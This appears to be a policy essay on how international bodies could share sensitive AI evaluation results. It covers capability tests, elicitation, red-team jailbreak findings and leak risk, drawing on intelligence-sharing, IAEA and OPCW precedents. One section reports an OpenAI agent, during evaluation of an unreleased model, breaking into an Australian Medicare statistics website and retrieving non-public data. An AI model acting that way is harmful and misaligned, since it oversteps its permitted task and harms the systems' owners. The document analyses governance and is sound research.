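# How International Bodies Could Handle Sensitive AI Evaluation Data

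## What AI evaluations produce and who might hold the results

Several governments run institutes that test advanced AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The findings matter to every country that a model can reach. Few countries can run the tests, because the company that built the model controls access to it, and those countries keep much of the material secret. States have faced similar problems with nuclear material, chemical plants, financial records and intelligence. Some of the bodies they set up collect secrets in one place, while in others national agencies keep their own files and share items with each other. Which arrangement could work for AI depends first on what the tests produce and why anyone wants to hide it.

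An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures developers add to stop users from getting harmful help, such as training the model to refuse. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for an ability that could cause harm if misused. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) links public testing institutes in several countries. Its *Best Practice* (2026) defines an evaluation more narrowly, as a set of tasks presented to a model, and leaves safeguard tests out of its scope. Government institutes, however, run both capability and safeguard tests and hold secrets from both. Capability data covers the scores, transcripts, test tasks, methods and model information that an evaluation produces or needs.

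A model rarely shows its full ability in reply to a plain question. Elicitation is the prompting, tools or training that testers use to bring out the most it can do. They might give the model a command line, have it write many answers and keep the best, or set several copies to criticise each other's work. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research finding that such techniques can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Testers who skip elicitation may judge a model harmless when a skilled attacker could draw out dangerous abilities.

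### An invented test, from start to finish

Suppose a company called Larkfield has trained a model and plans to release it in six weeks. It has agreed to pre-deployment access, which lets an outside tester use the model before the public does. The tester is a government institute in Larkfield's home state, meaning the state with jurisdiction over the developer. Larkfield, the institute and the figures are invented, but the steps follow practices that real testers and developers have described.

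Before the institute tests the model, its staff write the tasks, fix the scoring rules and draft the report, leaving gaps for the results. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account from that institute's first year, calls this preregistration; it spares testers from designing experiments while a release date approaches. The staff prepare sixty "capture-the-flag" puzzles, each requiring the model to break into a small computer system and retrieve hidden text. They also build a simulated company network that requires thirty steps to take over, from initial exploration to full control.

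Larkfield then gives the institute access through its servers to two versions of the model, the one meant for release and a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse requests. Larkfield promises not to log the institute's questions. OpenAI has described a similar arrangement for outside testers, who get early versions of models, models with fewer protections, a selection of the company's own results and, where needed, zero data retention. The institute gives the project a code name and lets only people on a named list open its files, as at AISI.

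Engineers spend a week tuning prompts and tools on practice puzzles, which they keep separate from the sixty scored ones because tuning on those would inflate the model's score. Each scored run has a cap on how much text the model may process. The helpful-only version solves 41 of the 60 puzzles and takes over the whole network in two attempts out of ten. Staff read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of the runs, and discover that in four of the solved puzzles someone had left the answer in a file and the model had read it. They exclude those four, which leaves 37 solved out of 56.

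Meanwhile a red team, a group that plays the attacker, works on the version meant for release. After two days it finds wording that gets past the safeguards. (Real teams can be quicker. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.) The institute sends Larkfield the exact wording, Larkfield changes its filters, and the red team tries again. The institute briefs its own ministers. Larkfield releases the model on schedule, and the institute publishes two pages of headline results.

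Six weeks is generous for an evaluation. AISI's early plan allowed one to two weeks for automated tests and their report, and several weeks for a full examination with expert red teams. In practice, AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

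A cyber evaluation score is hard to interpret without details of the test. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 73 per cent of expert-level puzzles and completed a 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take about 20 hours of human work. The model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether it could break into a well-defended system. Performance was also still rising when the runs reached their limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A foreign government that received only the three-in-ten result would learn little without the token limit and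 a description of the network, and a full description would come close to disclosing the material that a testing institute wants to protect.

### What each output could reveal

The Larkfield test produces six kinds of material: the test tasks, the elicitation method, the transcripts, the scores, the safeguard weakness, and facts about an unreleased model.

The institute wants to keep the test tasks secret from Larkfield because a developer that sees them can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next model's score then measures memory. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian industry ministry, adds that developers can use published questions to generate similar training material, so evaluators have to hold back a large share of their questions. Some tasks are also dangerous in themselves, since a good test of weapons knowledge may contain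 the correct answers.

Each side therefore has something it wants to keep from the other. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P<sub>M</sub> is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R<sub>M</sub> is what the owner requires from the evaluator. The problem exists when P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty. For example, the institute needs the helpful-only version that Larkfield wants to keep private, and Larkfield would need the institute's private puzzles to check the verdict.

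The record of the elicitation method shows which prompts and tools made the model better at hacking, and they would work for a criminal too. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) makes this point about detailed evaluation methods in general. A rival developer could also use the method to get better performance from its own product.

Transcripts contain most of the other material. By NAAIMES's definition, they can include the prompts, the model's replies and intermediate reasoning, the commands it ran and what the target systems sent back. Larkfield's transcripts therefore hold the puzzles, the elicitation prompts and, in the two successful network runs, a worked example of an attack. Charnock and colleagues warn that if the logs record the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token, a reader could use them to infer the model's size and parts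 of its architecture.

Scores can be sensitive before release, although they look harmless by comparison and institutes publish some of them. Competitors can learn from a pre-release score how good an unannounced product is, and foreign governments can learn how far the home state's industry has got. Thurnherr adds that leaked results could steer rivals or criminals towards lines of work they had not thought promising.

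The safeguard weakness is the most urgent item and probably the shortest-lived. Until Larkfield fixes it, anyone who learns the wording can use it. ISED likens publishing such findings in full to handing out an "adversarial playbook". But Larkfield needs the exact details to fix the weakness, so total secrecy would defeat the purpose of the test.

Finally, the institute has learned that the model exists, when it will be released, which versions Larkfield keeps and how the protections work. For its tests of safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Some testers also ask about design and training. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight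 months. Better architectures contribute to that progress, so a leaked design could save a competitor a great deal of money.

### Three reasons for secrecy

Officials who decline to share this material may have quite different harms in mind, and the remedies differ too.

The design, training methods and release plans are Larkfield's trade secrets. Larkfield can waive this protection, and part of it lapses on release day. The institute has its own reason to respect it, because a company that no law compels to cooperate may stop sharing information if the institute is careless. Thurnherr lists this among the main risks of sharing.

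The home state has a separate security interest in secrecy, which Larkfield cannot waive. The government may fear that a foreign state will catch up with its industry, or that the tests will expose what its own agencies know about methods of attack. This secrecy can even apply to the developer. UK AISI wrote in its first year that it was still working out how to disclose findings to a company when they bore on national security. Such secrecy is meant to keep information from foreign governments, which can include allies.

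The fear of misuse by others is that criminals or terrorists will obtain a working method. A foreign testing institute is a much smaller worry in this respect, provided it can keep the method secret. ISED counts the evaluation network's members among the trusted parties who could receive findings about jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak loses most of its danger once the developer has blocked it, whereas instructions for a weapon stay dangerous.

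Thurnherr's paper lists rival states and malicious groups together as dangers that follow from leaks. Separating them helps in designing an international body, because they call for different safeguards. Vetting and secure computers can reduce the risk that a partner institute lets a jailbreak reach criminals, but they do nothing for a home state that does not want the partner's government to know about it at all. The transcripts of the network attack raise all three concerns, which is why officials have to sort evaluation material item by item before they can decide what is fit to share.

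### Holding, deciding and seeing

A supranational body can bind its member states, or act on firms inside them, without each state's consent to each decision. A central organisation has its own staff who collect, hold and assess data. It may be supranational or depend on its members' consent. In a network, national agencies keep their own data and exchange items directly, with little or no central staff.

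The word "supranational" thus describes a power to decide, while the other two terms describe where the data sit. People who debate an "international agency for AI" often conflate the two and leave out a third question, who may read the files. An organisation can hold data that its member states never see, and it may have no power to demand more.

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, is supranational when it enforces competition law. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, is a central organisation that works through agreements with each state. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the evaluation network has ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, the United States and the European Union. At the network's first meeting, participants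 committed to share results "as appropriate", which leaves each of them to judge what is appropriate.

| Body | Who holds the data | Who may decide | Who may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission in competition cases (supranational) | Commission staff | The Commission, which can demand documents from a firm and fine it without its government's consent | Commission officials and national competition authorities, under a duty of secrecy; the accused firm sees the case file, minus other firms' business secrets |
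| IAEA (central organisation, resting on consent) | The agency's own staff | Each state, when it accepts an inspection agreement; a board of 35 states then rules on compliance | Agency staff who need the data; other states mostly receive conclusions |
| Evaluation network (network) | Each national institute | Each institute, for its own data | The partners that the supplying institute chooses |

The Commission is also a central organisation, because its own officials gather and keep the evidence. It differs from the IAEA in the middle column. In the network, the institute that produced an item answers all three questions about it. Intelligence services formalise this as originator control, under which whoever supplied information decides who else may see or use it.

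### Why a government without a developer wants the data

Australia has an AI safety institute but no company that builds the most advanced models. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks through software tools) broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of public models and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said the intrusion happened during the evaluation of an unreleased model and exposed no personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

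OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past evaluation and training runs, and emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email. For almost three months, a foreign company held the records that explained an intrusion into an Australian government system. Australia was one of many cases, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which agents took actions their users did not intend.

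Two kinds of capability data would have been useful to the Australian government. Transcripts of the run would have shown what the agent did and which weakness it used. Officials could have learned even earlier, from the unreleased model's scores on cyber tests, that such an agent might get into poorly defended public websites, which would have given them a reason to check their own.

The case for sharing has limits, though. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and a government can repair a weak website without foreign data. Sharing under a treaty or agreement also does not help if the information reaches the wrong inbox. OpenAI had sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the Australian side was slow as well. The agency's security staff took about a day and a half to begin dealing with the email, and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach only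 on 19 September.

Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome one. Under such a law, the Australian government would learn of incidents after they happen. To learn what an unreleased model can do, it would still depend on the developer or on another government that has already tested the model.

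## Why governments withhold intelligence from common bodies

A government that has tested a powerful AI model has to decide whom to tell about the results. AI testing is too new to offer a long record of such decisions, but intelligence services have faced the same choice for decades. Intelligence here means information that government agencies collect and analyse, much of it in secret, to help leaders recognise and deal with threats. European Union (EU) members are unusually well placed to pool intelligence because they share a market, courts and many enemies. They still withhold a great deal from each other, and the members of a wider AI body would have fewer ties.

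### The harm a leak can do

An intelligence report often shows how someone obtained it. If a service taps a minister's phone and the minister later reads a report of the call, he will change phones and the service will hear nothing more. *For our eyes only?* (Müller-Wille, 2004), a paper published by the EU's security research institute, puts the fear of exposing sources and methods first among the reasons member states refuse to share. Aldrich (2004), in *Transatlantic intelligence and security cooperation*, thought the habit of protecting sources was too settled to change. He expected services to keep sharing their most valuable material selectively and with one partner at a time.

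An AI testing institute that lets material leak runs a similar risk with its private test tasks and with developers' willingness to cooperate.

A government that shares intelligence also depends on how its partner behaves afterwards. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh writes in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* that a partner may "defect" by withholding information, distorting what it sends, or passing on what it receives.

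Shared intelligence can leak without a spy. Müller-Wille describes the "Trojan horse", a member that passes shared material to a friendly state outside the group without the original supplier's clearance. The member may mean no harm, but it does not know what the outside state already has, so it cannot tell what that state could work out from a seemingly minor fragment.

Other leaks come from weak institutions. In 2004, as NATO was admitting former communist states, Aldrich reported that some of their intelligence services paid so badly that it was hard to keep officials from selling information to criminals. Rich and experienced partners leak too. Webb, reviewing Walsh's book *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* in a CIA journal, wondered whether WikiLeaks' publication of classified American documents would make allies regard the United States as untrustworthy.

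A European government may also hold material that it has no right to share. Much of it comes from the United States, which decides who else may see it under a rule called originator control. Müller-Wille explains that European governments fear the United States would give them less intelligence if they shared more within the EU. They therefore do not build their own collection system, so they continue to depend on American intelligence.

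Distortion is the hardest form of defection to guard against, because a partner can mislead by selecting true facts as well as by inventing false ones. Fear of it grew after the 2003 Iraq war. Müller-Wille still thinks it is a poor reason to share less, because a service catches false reports by comparing them with others. His argument holds only if the reports have independent origins, since services that all rely on one informant can repeat the same false claim.

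### What a government gets back

A common body usually sends its reports to every member, whatever each has contributed. A government can therefore read the others' material while supplying none, which economists call free-riding. In *The social ties that bind*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Pepijn Tuinier found that members of the EU's intelligence-sharing arrangements have little way of knowing who contributes. One officer told him that the system "encourages to behave opportunistically". Contributing also takes money and time, because a service's staff have to translate each report and remove details that would identify the source before sending it to Brussels.

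Governments also give up bargaining power when they share with everyone. An intelligence service that gives a report to one partner can ask for something in return, and it can trade a different part of the same report to another. Once all the members have the report, nobody will trade anything for it. Much intelligence is also useful only while it is fresh. Müller-Wille notes that a state with better information can strengthen its leadership of a coalition.

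The United States has used this power to discourage rivals. According to Aldrich, it supplied Britain with intelligence as a "loss leader", a product sold below cost to win customers, partly because this made European alternatives less attractive. France tried to interest other European states in a joint system for satellite images and intercepted signals, but found nobody to share the cost and cancelled its Zenon satellite programme.

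Governments also expect less in return from a partner whose competence they doubt, because a weak service has little to offer and may misread what it receives. Müller-Wille argued that national services would take EU intelligence seriously only if it gave them something they could not easily obtain elsewhere, and Tuinier found that his interviewees still thought largely in those terms. A new AI institute with few engineers and no access to unreleased models would face the same doubts about its usefulness.

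Privacy law can stop an exchange that both sides want. Aldrich describes the negotiations over police data between the United States and Europol, the EU's police agency. European officials could not constitutionally hand over data that might contribute to a death sentence. The two sides reached an agreement in December 2002, but it relied on case-by-case assurances, and Aldrich thought its limits on passing data to others were weak. Differences between European laws also caused trouble. In 2004, Swedish telephone companies had to keep call records for three months and Italian ones for five years, so a record still available to police in Italy might no longer exist in Sweden.

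Privacy law is a smaller obstacle to sharing AI evaluation results, because most evaluations use invented systems and contain little about real people. It would matter more for logs of an incident such as the Medicare break-in.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A government should share an item when

B > p × L

where B is the benefit it expects in return, p is the probability that sharing leads to a leak, and L is the loss it would suffer from one. A fragile source makes L large. Careless or disloyal partners raise p, while free-riders and incompetent partners lower B. The loss of bargaining power lowers B too, since a shared secret can no longer buy anything. Privacy law lies outside the rule because it can forbid an exchange at any level of benefit.

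The probability of a leak rises with the number of recipients. Suppose that n members receive an item and that each has the same probability q of leaking it within a year. One member keeps the secret with probability 1 − q. If the members' risks are independent, all of them keep it with probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>, so the probability of at least one leak is

p = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

As an illustration, if each member of a body independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking within a year, the chance of at least one leak in that year would be about 4 per cent with 2 members, 18 per cent with 10 and 45 per cent with 30.

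The hypothetical institute that tested Larkfield's model now holds transcripts of two successful network attacks. If it values its partners' help at 10 units and would lose 100 units from a leak, it should share the transcripts as long as p, the probability of a leak, stays below 10 per cent. That probability is 9.6 per cent with five recipients and 11.4 per cent with six, so on these figures it should stop at five.

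That answer assumes that the benefit stays at 10 however many partners join. If every partner brings something new, a larger group can still be worthwhile. Each newcomer adds at most two percentage points to the risk, which is an expected loss of at most 2 units for the institute, so a partner that brings 3 units of benefit is worth including even as the thirtieth member. A partner that brings no benefit should be left out whatever the group's size.

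The chance of a leak also depends on how long the secret must be kept. If ten members have to keep an item secret for five years, the chance is 64 per cent. If the item is a jailbreak that the developer repairs within a month, the chance is below 2 per cent, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the year. On these numbers, ten institutes could reasonably exchange a jailbreak that the developer will soon repair, but they could not safely share instructions for a weapon.

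The formula assumes that members' risks are independent and equal, but in practice they are neither. One careless member with a 20 per cent risk and nine careful ones with 1 per cent each produce a combined risk of 27 per cent. Without the careless member, the combined risk falls to about 9 per cent, so checking each member's security may reduce risk more than limiting the number of members. If members share a computer system, their risks are not independent, because one intrusion can expose what every member has contributed. A central organisation would also have to count the risk to its own files, which the formula leaves out.

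### Oversight and trust

Governments cannot look up how trustworthy a foreign intelligence service is. They can either supervise a partner closely enough to reduce the risk of sharing intelligence with it, or judge whether to trust it.

In *Intelligence Sharing for Counter-Insurgency*, Walsh (2008) describes a remedy he calls hierarchy, in which a dominant state makes the main decisions and directly oversees what its junior partner does in the relevant field. The dominant state can then see whether the partner is withholding or leaking intelligence. The junior partner gives up some independence but gains access to intelligence it would not otherwise receive.

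The right to inspect other members is hard to obtain in a body whose members are nominally equal. The EU treaty leaves national security to each member state alone, and no member has the right to inspect another's intelligence service. In an AI body, the state that is home to the leading developers would be the most likely to demand this right. Its partners would have to let it check how they store the data and who reads it.

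Tuinier studied the alternative, trust, which he defines roughly as a willingness to set aside one's vulnerability because one has positive expectations of the other side. His thesis is a case study of the EU's intelligence arrangements, based on documents and on more than 65 hours of interviews with 47 senior professionals from national services and EU bodies in 15 countries. He didn't record the interviews because he feared that would make people guarded, so he wrote up his notes immediately afterwards. He sorted the notes by three beliefs about a partner: that it is able, that it keeps to shared norms (integrity), and that it wishes one well (benevolence).

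National officers cooperated less because they thought the EU's intelligence bodies were marginal, and many barely knew them. Beliefs about integrity had a moderate effect, because officers recognised each other's professional habits but distrusted the EU as an organisation. Beliefs about benevolence helped cooperation most, which surprised Tuinier. A sense of common purpose made some officers willing to contribute more than they received, which the free-rider argument would not predict. Personal acquaintance mattered more than relations between governments, and officers posted to the EU bodies valued them more than their colleagues at home did.

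These findings should be treated with some caution. Tuinier picked the EU because he expected trust to be easier to observe there than in most intelligence partnerships, and the pandemic prevented him from watching officers at work. The officers he interviewed may also have described their own motives too favorably. Interviews can show that officers believe trust leads them to share intelligence, but not how much secret material they share or how sensitive it is.

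### How Europe has tried to pool intelligence

The Club de Berne, or Berne Group, brings together the heads of European security services. It began in 1971 with six services and had 17 by 2004. According to Aldrich, the heads met twice a year, their staff trained together, and Britain ran a communications network for the members. The club operates outside the EU's institutions. *Intelligence Cooperation in the European Union* (2017) points out that it does not expect members to share all their relevant intelligence. Each service can therefore decide separately what to share with each recipient.

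This loose arrangement has produced results. Early in 2001, European services found signs that Osama bin Laden's network was planning bombings in Europe. They exchanged information, and by mid-April coordinated operations in several countries had led to 18 arrests. Aldrich takes this as evidence that the club was working fairly well.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the club set up the Counter Terrorism Group, which has a wider membership and writes joint assessments of terrorist threats. Tuinier counts 30 services in it and describes the cooperation as intense. This seems to conflict with the leak arithmetic, which gives 30 members a 45 per cent risk, but the true q may be far below 2 per cent. The choice of material probably matters too. When the group discussed a shared database in 2004, its members planned to fill it with background information on suspects and leave out sensitive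 material. A leak from it would do less damage, so the members could accept a higher risk.

The EU's Intelligence Centre, INTCEN, is closer to a central organisation. It belongs to the EU's diplomatic service in Brussels and writes assessments for the EU's foreign policy chief. It has no special powers to collect intelligence and relies on public sources, reports from EU staff and whatever national services choose to send. Tuinier cites an estimate of about 150 staff, against roughly 6,500 at Germany's foreign intelligence service. Not every member state sends staff, and most of those who work there are permanent EU officials.

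INTCEN's weakness gives national services little reason to send it their best work. Giving it more power might improve the work, but Tuinier expects this would provoke bureaucratic resistance. In *Intelligence-Sharing in the European Union*, Walsh (2006) finds that the Berne Group, Europol and the EU's military staff provide useful technical channels for distributing intelligence but do not overcome governments' mistrust of each other's interests.

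Proposals for a stronger body have met the same obstacles for more than twenty years. Around the time of the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, Belgium and Austria called for a European agency modelled on America's FBI. Aldrich observed that such calls came mostly from states with little intelligence capacity. Britain, which had a great deal, refused, and its minister for Europe said the EU should confine itself to strategic assessments and leave the real work to national services. Müller-Wille, writing two months before the bombings, had also advised against new agencies. He wanted the EU to strengthen INTCEN's predecessor and build a secure network so that national services could communicate directly.

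Some politicians later wanted to turn Europol into a central hub for intelligence on crime and terrorism. The Martens Centre's *Intelligence sharing and the fight against terrorism in the EU* (2016) judged this very unlikely, because ministers could promise more sharing in public but could not get their own agencies to comply. Gruszczak, in *Prospects for stronger and more effective European intelligence cooperation*, describes similar behaviour by whole governments, which endorsed a bigger EU role but then supplied little intelligence. The causes he lists include low trust in the EU's abilities, differing laws and repeated spy scandals in member states.

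Doubts about the United States have since revived the idea. Finabel (2025), a paper from an organisation of European army commanders, reports that worries about America's willingness to share intelligence were drawing European agencies together, although a lack of trust remained their biggest problem. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the European Commission was preparing its own intelligence unit, partly staffed from national services. The Commission said then that it was considering such a unit and had set no timetable. The unit would still need national services to send it material, as INTCEN does.

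### When governments share anyway

The record of failed plans for a powerful agency can make cooperation look weaker than it is. Mai'a Davis Cross, a political scientist, has argued that intelligence professionals in Europe form a network across governments, and that their informal contacts have produced more integration than the official structures suggest. She also stresses open sources, meaning information that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as news reports and public records. A common body can collect these without asking a national service to give up a secret.

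Tuinier's interviews support her on the value of personal networks. He is more doubtful about open sources. He could find no basis for the claim, common among writers on intelligence, that between 80 and 96 per cent of intelligence products can rest on them. He also argues that the EU's newer tasks, such as military missions and tracing cyberattacks, require technical detail that only closed sources provide. An international body that gathered only published AI test scores would face a similar limit.

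In the first years after the EU created its diplomatic service, the output of the EU's two intelligence bodies rose by about 40 per cent a year. Tuinier attributes this to a growing number of customers and requests. The growth suggests that a modest central office can be useful without the power to demand anything. It does not prove that governments released more of their secrets, since staff can write many reports from open sources and existing material.

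Governments share more sensitive material when they need something that only the other side has. *Intelligence Sharing*, an Oxford Research Group interview with Walsh, gives the example of the United States, which distrusted West Germany during the cold war but shared intelligence with it because it was such a valuable partner. The same need can lead states to give intelligence to international inspectors. The Five Eyes, a group of English-speaking allies, have gone much further in sharing intercepted communications.

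The Madrid bombings showed how dangerous it can be to keep such intelligence separate. French and Spanish police had taken an interest in some of the suspects in 2001, and Moroccan police had put two of them on a list after bombings in Casablanca in 2003. Later inquiries also found connections in Germany and Norway. As Aldrich puts it, each country seemed to have a few pieces of a widely scattered puzzle. Pooling this information might not have prevented the attack, but no single service could have assembled it from its own files.

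A country without a leading AI developer has less information to trade, but it may still have some that others lack. After the Medicare break-in, for example, Australia had the records of the system the agent entered and of how Australian staff responded.

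## Central organisations that collect and verify secret data

The EU's Intelligence Centre can only work with what national services choose to send it. The bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical plants get more information, because treaties oblige their member states to report certain facts and let foreign officials check them. The reports contain trade secrets and sometimes military secrets. Governments tolerate these obligations because they want assurance that their neighbours are not building banned weapons, and because the inspectors are allowed to tell outsiders very little of what they learn.

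### From a nuclear declaration to a vote

The IAEA calls its checks on civilian uranium and plutonium "safeguards". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a "comprehensive safeguards agreement" with the agency. According to FDD (2021), a monograph from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the state gives the agency specific information about its nuclear sites and activities, and the agency inspects them.

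A plant's operator records each batch of nuclear material that arrives, leaves or changes form, and passes the records to a national authority. That authority sends the IAEA the design of each plant and an inventory of all the nuclear material in the country, followed by regular reports of changes. At this stage the operator, the national officials and the IAEA staff who need the figures for their work can see them, but other governments cannot. If a design is especially sensitive, IAEA staff can study the drawings on the state's premises instead of receiving a copy.

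A company may still worry that its competitors will learn its secrets. Under its rules for such cases, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) weighs the owner's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and takes into account the IAEA's own duty to protect commercial secrets. A document withheld from the American public is not automatically withheld from the IAEA. The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, also forbids staff to take instructions from any government or to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work.

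Inspectors then visit the plant. They audit the books, count and weigh containers, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. How often they may visit depends on the material. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints the agency's 1965 rules, which still shape its agreements with a few states outside the treaty. Under these rules, plutonium counts at its full weight, but uranium counts at its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, which is the share of isotopes that a bomb needs. At a research facility, 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent counts as 100 × 0.2², or 4 "effective kilograms", and inspectors may make one routine inspection a year. The same weight of plutonium counts as 100, and inspectors have a right of access at all times when the total is above 60. Inspectors may not operate the plant or direct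 its staff.

States can refuse individual inspectors, and Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones in 2023.

Back at the agency, analysts compare the declaration with what the inspectors measured. They look for "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120, ships 100 and counts 418.5 at the end. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 520 − 518.5 = 1.5 kilograms. Some gap is normal because no measurement is exact. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.6 kilograms, this gap is 2.5 standard deviations, and measurement error alone would produce one at least that large about once in 160 stocktakings. The agency would ask for an explanation. Its inspectors also re-measure some items themselves, since an operator who has stolen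 plutonium could falsify the figures to bring the MUF to zero.

Inspectors can check a declared quantity of plutonium by weighing it themselves, because its mass doesn't depend on who measures it. An AI capability score is harder to check this way because it depends on elicitation, meaning how the evaluator prompts the model and otherwise draws out its abilities. If an inspector's score differed from the developer's, the inspector would first have to find out whether the developer had hidden something or had only used weaker prompts.

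The agency's permanent staff, called the secretariat, then draw a conclusion about each state, for example that all declared material remained in peaceful use. They report their conclusions and difficulties once a year to the Board of Governors, the committee of member states that runs the agency. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) likens this report to an annual health check. Serious cases, such as Iran and Syria at that time, got separate reports. These officially go only to member states, but journalists have often obtained the ones on Iran within hours. The staff keep the underlying measurements, but may give the Board specific facts it needs to judge a case.

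The IAEA's Board has 35 members. Under the Statute, the outgoing Board picks the states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the leading one in each region, and the conference of all members elects the other 22. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, while the budget needs two-thirds. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a decision can pass with the support of fewer than half the Board's members. This happened in June 2011, when the Board declared Syria in breach of its obligations by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The Board's censure of Iran in June 2024 had broader support, passing by 20 votes to 2, with China and Russia against and 12 states abstaining, according to FDD's *IAEA Members Vote to Censure Iran Over Nuclear Violations* (2024).

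If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it must report this to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's technical help and ask for the return of materials. Anything harsher, such as sanctions, is up to the Security Council, where five states have a veto.

Political judgment therefore enters at the last step, after the technical work. Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the agency's safeguards department, asked in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* who decides that a state is in non-compliance and how to tell a breach from a minor reporting oversight. He also asked why the Board had not reported South Korea and Egypt to the Security Council after their cases came up in 2004 and 2005. The same facts could lead to different outcomes depending on who the state's friends were, and an AI body with a similar board would be open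 to the same complaint.

Members also find it hard to change the Board. In 1999 they approved an amendment to enlarge it from 35 seats to 43, but the amendment needs the formal consent of two-thirds of all members to take effect. The IAEA was still urging governments to accept it in an undated leaflet issued under the current director general, Rafael Grossi.

### Chemical plants and the rules on secrecy

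The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Its member states declared their chemical weapons and have since destroyed them under inspection. They still declare industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. Companies send data on these plants to a national authority, which forwards it to the OPCW's secretariat. Inspectors visit some of the plants and check them against the declarations. Unresolved questions go to an Executive Council of 41 states, which decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes.

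Governments see more of each other's data at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) than at the IAEA. The OPCW's secretariat routinely gives members the declarations they need to judge whether others are complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention. This makes the rules on secrecy more important, and the negotiators put them in a separate annex, the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information ("Confidentiality Annex")*. Its four parts cover general principles, staff conduct, the protection of sensitive sites during inspections, and breaches. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave.

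OPCW (2008), a supplement to the handbook for national authorities, sets out three levels of classification.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a state or a company | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Possible substantial damage | Unpublished facts about production processes, inspection plans and reports |
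| Highly protected | Serious damage to national security or commercial secrecy, or to the treaty | Samples from inspected sites, process diagrams, lists of customers |

The state that supplies an item chooses its classification level. Even an unclassified item stays out of public view unless that state agrees to release it. Much of the system is deliberately old-fashioned. Diplomats deliver confidential documents by appointment, in a particular room at headquarters, in front of two staff members. Under the handbook, governments should not use email, post or couriers. When the secretariat circulates a confidential paper for a meeting, each member state gets one copy and must send an authorised person to collect it.

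Inspectors can read highly sensitive material, such as site plans, at the plant and leave it there, so it never enters the organisation's files in The Hague. If they come across a secret that has nothing to do with the treaty, they are not allowed to record it. Similarly, in an AI test, foreign evaluators could read Larkfield's transcripts in the institute's own building and take home only their notes on the agreed question.

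The head of the secretariat investigates suspected leaks and can discipline staff. If a confidentiality dispute involves both a member state and the organisation, it goes to a special commission of 20 people, whom the member states nominate and appoint. A major weakness is that, under the annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. If a leak exposed a company's valuable process, the person responsible could be punished, but the company could still receive nothing from the OPCW.

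#### Managed access

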